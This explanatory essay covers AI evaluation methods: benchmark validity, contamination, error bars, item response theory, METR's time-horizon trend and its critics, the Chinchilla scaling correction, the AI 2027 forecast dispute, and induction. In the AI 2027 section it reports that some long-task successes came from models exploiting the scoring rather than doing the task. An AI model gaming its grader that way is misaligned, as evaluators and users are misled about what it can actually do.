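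The 29 reviewers were experts in machine learning and language processing who borrowed their standards from psychometrics. Psychologists don't always meet those standards either. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) complains that the criteria a measure has to meet are unclear, even though every psychology student should know Cronbach and Meehl's paper. AI researchers had already asked for better evidence before this review. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that benchmark makers should measure how well success on their benchmark predicts success at real tasks.

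### Test questions in the training data

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. This **contamination** is a form of the data leakage that invalidated many studies in other sciences. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can work out 70% of the rest, it will score 76%. Bean and colleagues point out that contamination can happen even if developers act in good faith.

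When other researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason, but the new questions may also have been harder, as the replacement ImageNet photographs were. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem is a cleaner test, because the arithmetic stays the same. Some models' scores still shift a lot, but this could be because the models are sensitive to irrelevant details, not because they have memorised the originals.

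Benchmark makers can keep some questions private, or add a distinctive string of characters to their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but they still have to decide what counts as cheating. Cronbach and Meehl discussed the same problem with coaching. A test is still a good measure if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but not if it improves only the score. By that standard, developers may train a model on thousands of other word problems if it also gets better at the sums people actually ask it to do, which nobody can check from the benchmark alone.

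### Error bars

A benchmark score is also an estimate, because a different set of questions would give a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample of all possible questions. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the same formula that would have applied to Kinsey's figures if his sample had been random.

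This formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The benchmark MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French probably can't solve it in Thai either, so its 2,500 answers contain less information than answers to 2,500 different problems would. Miller's correction takes each pair of answers in a group of related answers, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, and adds up the products. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the standard error grows. For MGSM, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, as if the benchmark had only about 700 independent questions. For DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, it tripled.

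Comparing two models question by question can make the result more precise. Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 770. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so B might be better. But if we also know that both models answered 740 questions correctly, A alone answered 60 and B alone answered 30, we can base the comparison on the 90 questions where they differed, and the interval shrinks to between 1.1 and 4.9 points.

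Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. This probably makes the ranking look less reliable than it is, because Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not pair the models' answers to each question. Even without pairing, each of the three gaps would have been significant if tested alone, with a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03.

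The usual formula fails badly when a benchmark is small. If a model answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly, *p* is 1 and the standard error is √(1 × 0/30), or zero. The 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval. With a perfect score, its lower limit is

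*n* / (*n* + 1.96²) = 30 / 33.84, or 88.6%.

A model that is right 88.6% of the time would still answer all 30 questions on a test correctly in about one attempt out of 38. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That error is modest, and with thousands of questions the usual method and its alternatives give nearly the same answer. But the hardest benchmarks are often small because experts have to write every question. One mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark has only 15 problems.

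None of these intervals accounts for badly chosen questions. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling. The rest have the same problem as Kinsey's sample, which was not chosen at random either.

### One scale for questions and models

A score of 67% means little unless we know how hard the questions were. **Item response theory** is a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

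P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%, and if its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Suppose model A gets two questions right out of three, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. The best estimate of its ability is 0.8, because its chances on the three questions would then be 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to two correct answers. Model B also gets two out of three, but its questions have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, so its estimated ability is 2.8. On a question of difficulty 2, A would have a 23% chance and B 69%. The two models have the same score but very different estimated abilities, though a real test would need far more questions to estimate them.

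The Rasch model estimates how difficult questions are by comparing them with each other. Among models that got exactly one of two questions right, the number that solved only the first, divided by the number that solved only the second, should be about e^(*b*₂ − *b*₁), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the questions' difficulties. If 30 models solved only the first and 10 solved only the second, the second is harder by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. This holds whether the models were strong or weak, because ability cancels out of the ratio.

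Fuller versions of item response theory allow for guessing and for questions that separate strong from weak test-takers unusually well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar curve for its time horizons, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. But the Rasch model works only if questions that are harder for one test-taker are harder for all. Contamination breaks that rule because an AI model may have memorised a hard question but not an easy one.

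### Tests made for people

Psychologists checked their tests on people, but a model may give the same answer as a person for a different reason. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from a study, described in *GYROval* (2026), in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Questionnaires often ask about a trait in opposite ways, such as whether someone is talkative and whether they are quiet. People who agree with one kind of statement mostly disagree with the other. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Response bias, such as agreeing with every statement, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

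Checking whether answers are consistent with one another is common, but it may not show whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers to a personality test were consistent with one another but did not group into the five traits that the test measures in people.

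A model can't pass a maths test by agreeing with everything, so these results don't discredit GSM8K. The general worry still applies to it, though. Zhang and Ma (2026) write in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that people and models may produce similar responses from different internal representations. For some purposes this doesn't matter. Cronbach and Meehl noted that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something useful. A company choosing a model to do its accounts can take the same view, but it needs evidence from models, not schoolchildren, that the benchmark predicts performance.

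In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the review of 445 benchmarks, looked for such evidence in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Kearns used factor analysis, a way to test whether a few hidden abilities could explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. In the standard version, one ability accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Earlier researchers had compared a similar result to general intelligence in people. Kearns argued that this ability largely reflects model size, because models with more parameters do better at almost everything, and that people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

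Kearns therefore built a model in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve like Rasch's. Two large abilities accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one for 14%. However, a version that used the curve but ignored size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The single general ability therefore seems to have broken up because of the curve, not the allowance for size.

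Kearns also left out each task in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.637). That p-value comes from treating the two sets of errors as separate samples, although both methods predicted the same 19 tasks. Pairing the errors, as Miller recommends for benchmark scores, gives a p-value of about 0.18. That is still weak evidence, and about 70% of the improvement came from a single task.

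It is also unclear what population these models represent. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Public collections contain many near-copies. An earlier study of the same leaderboard started with 3,862 models and kept 591, mainly to remove redundant ones.

### Failing the easy questions

Someone who can win a programming contest can nearly always count coffee mugs. Under the Rasch model, a test-taker given one question of difficulty 3 and one of −3 is about 400 times as likely to solve only the easy one as only the hard one. AI models often don't follow this pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, in groups of four closely related prompts. One prompt asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Several models got it wrong,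 even though leading models have reached gold-medal standard at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Part of the explanation may be that seeing and programming are different abilities, and no single scale can describe both. Psychometricians have versions of item response theory that include several abilities, but researchers still have to find out which abilities models have, and a list of human abilities may be the wrong place to start.

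The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People make mistakes too, so few would be perfect by this standard.

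The team also chose the prompts partly because models failed them. It built each group from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd. The 85.8% therefore can't be used to estimate how often the best models fail at easy tasks in general. The results do show that a single average can hide differences that matter to users. The same five models scored 100% when one correct answer in four attempts was enough. That might satisfy a programmer who can test each answer and try again, but an unsupervised automated process needs the right answer every time.

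## How far can AI trend lines be extrapolated?

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, which makes it a poor measure of progress over many years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's **time horizon**, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, they predicted that AI would manage month-long tasks by about 2030. Critics have since disputed the figures for how long tasks take humans, the shape of the trend and the extrapolation.

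### From tasks to a trend line

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had 170 tasks, and a version from January 2026 has 228. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

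Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

This is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, with the time a task takes people as the measure of difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the AI model has a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task, 60% on a six-hour task and 82% on a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 71 minutes, so it can still fail a fifth of tasks of that length.

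A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. AI is usually much faster than people at tasks it can do, so the horizon is not how long the model works. The success rate is also an average, and the model's chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

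METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through them. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, which multiplies the horizon by about seven in a year. The 95% confidence interval is 104 to 158 days, which corresponds to multiplying the horizon by between five and eleven in a year.

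### Measurements at the edge of the test

The o3 and GPT-5 figures below come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| AI model | METR's result appeared | Task suite | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 hours 17 minutes |
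| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Original | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 228 tasks | 12 hours (corrected) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 228 tasks | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | Extended | About a working week |

The later estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote in a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6 the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that the best models failed, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, according to its January 2026 announcement of the new suite. When it added Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

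In November, METR extended the suite and published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

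### A curve that was too flat

METR found one mistake in its own statistics. Until March 2026, its fitting program applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, the steepness of the curve. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones. A flatter curve pushes that point further out. If a curve passes through 80% at 71 minutes, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.55 moves its 50% point from 12 hours to nearly 15.

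Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, which is about five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported.

In a METR research note that month, Alexander Barry also tried other curves. In one test he counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6. This improved the model's results but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because removing a few failures on very easy tasks made the whole curve steeper. Across the reasonable alternatives he tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35%, and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

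### Were the human testers too slow?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the human completion times. The original suite took 97 of its 170 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and for those METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited the testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour. When it compared similar testers with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved".

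Hourly pay rewards slowness, but METR also paid the fastest person on a task a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everybody took. Suppose the testers on a task earn $80 an hour and take four hours on average. Taking an extra hour earns a tester $80, while finishing first earns a $320 bonus. Hurrying pays if saving an hour raises someone's chance of finishing first by more than 25 percentage points, which is plausible with only three competitors. People who expected to lose had less reason to hurry, so the pay may well have made some people take longer. Its effect is less certain than Witkin suggests, however.

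In Barry's note, METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. Barry calculated that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but would hardly change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. However, he had to estimate each task's true length from the same pool of testers, so his calculation measures how much they disagreed with each other and can't show whether they were all slower than other engineers.

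An error that inflates every human time by the same factor would change the horizons but not their growth rate. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and correcting them would lower the line without changing its slope. AI would then reach any given horizon 2.3 doublings later, or about 16 months at the original pace. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knows the project would probably be faster.

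Witkin replies that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. Nobody can do a one-second task in much less than a second, but an expert might finish a "ten-hour" task in one hour. This would change the slope, though not necessarily by much. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. If the human times are right for the shortest tasks but increasingly overestimated for longer ones, reaching tenfold for the longest, the true range is a factor of 1,000. That range contains three-quarters as many doublings, so a doubling time of seven months would become 9.3 months.

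The recent acceleration is more fragile because it depends on a narrower range of tasks. Suppose horizons appear to grow from two hours to 12, but the human times are inflated by twice as large a factor for 12-hour tasks as for two-hour ones. The real growth is then threefold rather than sixfold, and the doubling time is 63% longer than it appears. Kwa's note mentions a colleague's similar worry that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 because most of the longer tasks had no measured human times.

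*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included uncertainty about the human completion times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also discards failed attempts, which counts against Witkin's argument because someone giving up after six hours is evidence that a task is long. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also change if stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks, but testing for this bias would require more data from METR.

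Witkin also worried that models had seen some of the tasks in training. METR repeated its analysis on private tasks only, and most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public code-optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Witkin's objections are good reasons not to read the horizons as the time an expert would need. But they don't explain why successive models complete longer tasks, so his verdict that the graph is worthless goes too far.

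### Had growth already started to slow?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accepted METR's horizons but fitted a different curve to them. They used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later levels off at a ceiling. They estimated that its turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted their paper.

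They did not state the ceiling, but it can be estimated because a sigmoid reaches exactly half its ceiling at the turning point. METR's horizons for the leading models were 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes in July. If the curve passed between them, it was at about 1 hour 43 minutes at the turning point in early June, which puts the ceiling near three and a half hours.

The simple sigmoid turned out to be wrong within months. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, on the original suite, in December, but the confidence interval reached well below the sigmoid's ceiling, so that result alone could not show the sigmoid was wrong. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview then scored 12 hours and at least 16 hours on the new suite. Even if the new tasks had doubled every horizon, those scores would correspond to six hours and at least eight hours on the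 original suite. Barry's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, after leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise, was still over five hours.

Ge and colleagues had reported that the curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the errors in the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. If a curve gives ten minutes for a model whose horizon is one minute, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but its squared error is only 81. If it gives 165 minutes for a horizon of 150, it is wrong by 10%, and its squared error is 225. On a logarithmic scale, the first squared error is nearly 600 times the second.

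Measuring errors in raw time rewards a curve for matching the last few models and gives the early years almost no weight. It also favours whichever curve the researchers fitted by that measure, here the sigmoid. The sigmoid also had an extra adjustable parameter, and the researchers tested it on the same data they had used to fit it. They admitted that the comparison was unfair.

They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which an AI system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into systems in 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid. The turning point for basic ability came in November 2024, and the one for reasoning would come in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

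At a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies a horizon of about seven hours by July 2026. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, so both forecasts were too low. The November update shows no flattening either. Ge and colleagues had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They were right that METR's data could not rule out a plateau, but both of their curves placed it too early.

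### Tenfold jumps of different sizes

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with time, assuming only that it never falls. Difficulty rose fairly steadily across most task lengths but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

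One possible reason is that, in METR's recordings, its testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If one task takes longer than another mainly because its instructions are longer, the extra minutes may be weak evidence that it is harder for an AI model.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by cross-validation, holding out about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks each time. Their predictions were more accurate than those of METR's method, in a version where all models share one slope, on all 12 measures used. The measures overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate wins, and for most individual models the improvement was within the margin of error. The improvement came mainly from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest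 models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

They did not challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's line may therefore track general ability on its tasks better than it tracks the time those tasks take people. Neither version can predict how difficulty will rise for tasks longer than 30 hours, because the suite they studied had none.

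### The Chinchilla correction

Developers extrapolate another kind of trend when they decide how to spend a training budget. They train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and use it to plan a large one. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. E is the level that the loss cannot go below, however large the model or its training data. The researchers estimated the other constants from their smaller models.

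"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also used two simpler methods, which both suggested about 20 training tokens per parameter. The paper's own large model, Chinchilla, followed that ratio, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. But the constants published for the paper's loss formula implied roughly 70 tokens per parameter for a compute budget of that size.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants fitted the data poorly, and their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The new constants implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, which strengthened DeepMind's main advice. DeepMind's researchers traced the error to a program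 that had stopped before it found the best fit.

The correction mattered more for extrapolation. It raised the estimated loss floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above the floor under the original constants and about 0.16 above it under the new ones. Better fitting of the same formula to nearly the same data cut the estimated remaining improvement by about a third.

A smooth fit can also mislead if the experiments behind it share a flaw. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a developer with 100 times as much computing power should train a model 29 times as large. Hoffmann's simpler methods suggested a model about ten times as large. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the difference to three causes that no one could have found from Kaplan's curves alone: how Kaplan's team had counted the computation in a network's last layer, a warm-up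 period that was too long for small models, and training settings that the team had not adjusted for each model size.

Even a correct formula for loss does not determine what a model will be able to do. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues studied how well losses predicted performance on particular tasks and found a predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they examined.

### The dispute over AI 2027

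In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human programmers in 2027 and soon transforms the world. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend and gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

That June a physicist who blogs as titotal objected in a long critique that this assumption largely determined the answer. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and so on, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever it is today. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches a working month of 167 hours in about 28 months. One that starts at less than a second, a thousand times shorter, takes 39. Under ordinary exponential growth, the shorter starting horizon would add 45 months instead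 of 11.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, thanked titotal, corrected some errors and accepted that a widely shared graph had not shown the model's real output. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI able to do any task a person can would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. He also argued that people who ignore forecasts of short timelines are betting on longer ones.

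The argument about infinite horizons is a good reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, and Kwa accepts it in his note. But the argument gives no reason to choose 10%, and with 5% the limit moves from 45 months to 90. Kwa points out that the group's later model has the same weakness. Changing a single number, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

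The curve has done badly in the short run, though it was early by less than a year. A reader in tdo's thread noted that it showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes that August. Metavert gives three to four hours for the strongest models that METR had assessed by October 2026. Metavert also warns that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.

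### What a good fit leaves open

The early part of a sigmoid is almost impossible to tell apart from an exponential. If both start out the same, the sigmoid is a tenth below the exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and half as high at its midpoint. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a single model measured at the midpoint could still appear to be on the exponential. Measuring several models would reveal the difference sooner, but only after growth had begun to slow.

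Nguyen and Fithian, like Barry, tested their curves on held-out tasks rather than held-out dates. These tests show how well a curve predicts a known model's results on unfamiliar tasks, but not whether the trend will continue, which researchers can only test with models that do not exist yet.

Anyone extrapolating the trend also has to choose which years to fit. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Growing from 16 hours in May 2026 to one working month would take 3.4 doublings. At 210 days each, AI would get there in April 2028, and at 129 days, in July 2027. METR's original line pointed to 2030, although it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons.

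So far, the main risk in extrapolating has been predicting too little progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that AI's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The long-run trend implied less than 20. By March her forecast already seemed much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is close to the top of her range.

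This record is evidence that the trend was robust, but it will continue only as long as its causes do. Part of the recent growth came from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. How much more growth this training can produce depends on the supply of such problems, the cost of computing and whether developers find new methods, and a list of horizons and dates includes none of these.

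Growth on METR's tasks may also not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's with data OpenAI and Google had released about their internal research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could arise because the extrapolations used a different index of AI ability rather than METR's own measurements of those models, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But real work also has unclear goals and results that no program can score, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

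## Which criticisms need knowledge of the field?

Anyone who knows statistics can check how METR fitted its curve, because a fitting error is an error whatever the data measure. This kind of criticism is content-neutral. A prediction that AI's progress is about to slow is domain-dependent, because it holds only if the critic's assumptions about AI are true. Philosophers disagree about how much scientific reasoning is content-neutral, and John Norton thinks very little of it is.

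### The same rules everywhere

Deductive logic makes the best case that a method can be independent of subject matter, because a critic can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing the field. *What Are the Drivers of Induction?* (Reiss 2019) gives a deliberately silly example, with the premises that wallabies are bigger than kangaroos if pigs can fly, and that pigs can fly. The conclusion that wallabies are bigger than kangaroos is false, but it follows from the premises, and it would still follow if the sentences were about tax or enzymes.

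Probability theory works the same way. Reiss points out that Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, is itself a piece of deduction. In his example, a test detects 95% of the people who have a disease and clears 99% of those who don't, and 15% of the patients have it. The chance that a patient who tests positive is ill is then

0.95 × 0.15 / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85) = 94%.

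Anyone who accepts the three figures has to accept the fourth. But if only 1% of the patients are ill, the fourth figure is 49%, and the critic has to know something about the clinic to tell which result is right.

Statisticians prove many results about how common errors will be if the data arose in a certain way. They can apply these results to any subject, but deciding whether the data did arise that way takes knowledge of the field. Critics can also point out contradictions without knowing the field. Ballantyne remarks that Socrates didn't have to trespass on prominent Athenians' crafts to show that their beliefs were inconsistent.

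### Bismuth and wax

Most scientific conclusions go beyond the data, so deduction can't justify them. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. Chemists accept the first after a few measurements because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. The second is poor because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

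According to Norton, this fact about elements justifies the inference about bismuth, and no general rule for moving from "some" to "all" could. Philosophers have tried to repair the rule by restricting it to things that are uniform in the right way, but he argues that they can't specify the right way without appealing to the chemistry. His slogan "All induction is local" expresses his view that every inference beyond the data needs such a fact.

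Three samples are too few to support a general claim about wax but enough to support one about bismuth. A statistician who objected to the sample size could not tell from the measurements whether the objection was correct.

Norton extends the argument to methods that statisticians regard as general. The conclusion of a randomised trial depends on the physical fact that chance decided who got the treatment. Choosing the simplest curve through a set of points also depends on facts. The areas of squares form a curve when plotted against side length, but a straight line when plotted against side length squared, so "simple" means little until someone has chosen the variables. Norton says that scientists studying something that grows would rightly prefer an exponential to a polynomial that fits equally well, because exponentials appear in the laws of growth.

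His theory also suggests a practical step for critics. They can ask the researchers which fact their conclusion depends on, and someone can then check that fact, which is much easier than judging how reliable a rule of inference is in general. In the antibiotic trial that misled the statistician, the conclusion depended on the researchers having taken every sample before treatment began.

### Is all induction local?

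Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, accepts the bismuth example but doubts that every inference works that way. On Norton's account, people can learn something by induction only if they already know a fact that justifies the step. Chemists know that elements are uniform because they inferred it from earlier samples, and that inference required another such fact, and so on. Before the first induction, people knew only what they had observed and what followed logically from it. Kelly doubts that this knowledge could justify any step beyond observation.

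Norton had answered in advance that the chain might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience, though he left open how. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, calls Norton's answers inadequate and argues that his local inferences, if they are any good, must also involve general principles.

Others think Norton leaves things out. Reiss agrees with Norton that universal rules of induction fail, but adds that scientists also rely on theories, on simplifications they know to be false, and on values. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the central disputes among theories of induction concern standards and aims, not facts about the subject. For example, two statisticians might agree about everything in a brain scan but disagree about how many real effects they would accept missing to avoid one false alarm.

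Kelly's objection matters a great deal to anyone trying to answer a sceptic about all induction, but much less to the critic of a drug trial, because doctors already know a lot about drugs. Kelly himself says that Norton's opponents can agree that much or even most actual inductive reasoning is local. If so, content-neutral criticism can establish whether a conclusion follows from the researchers' assumptions, but usually not whether those assumptions suit the case.

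### Doing a science and talking about it

How much of the field does a critic have to learn? The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with **contributory expertise** can do the science, such as building a detector or running an experiment. People with **interactional expertise** can't, but they can discuss it competently with those who do, in the same technical language.

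Collins had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, but he had never worked on a detector. In a small test in 2006, he and one of those physicists answered the same seven questions about the subject, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

Collins and Evans think this ability comes from long conversation and nobody can get it from reading alone. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber co-wrote a journal article that linked signals from his detectors to bursts of gamma rays. An outsider could have mistaken the article for a normal contribution to the field, but Collins found that the specialists had ignored it because they had long ago stopped trusting Weber's results.

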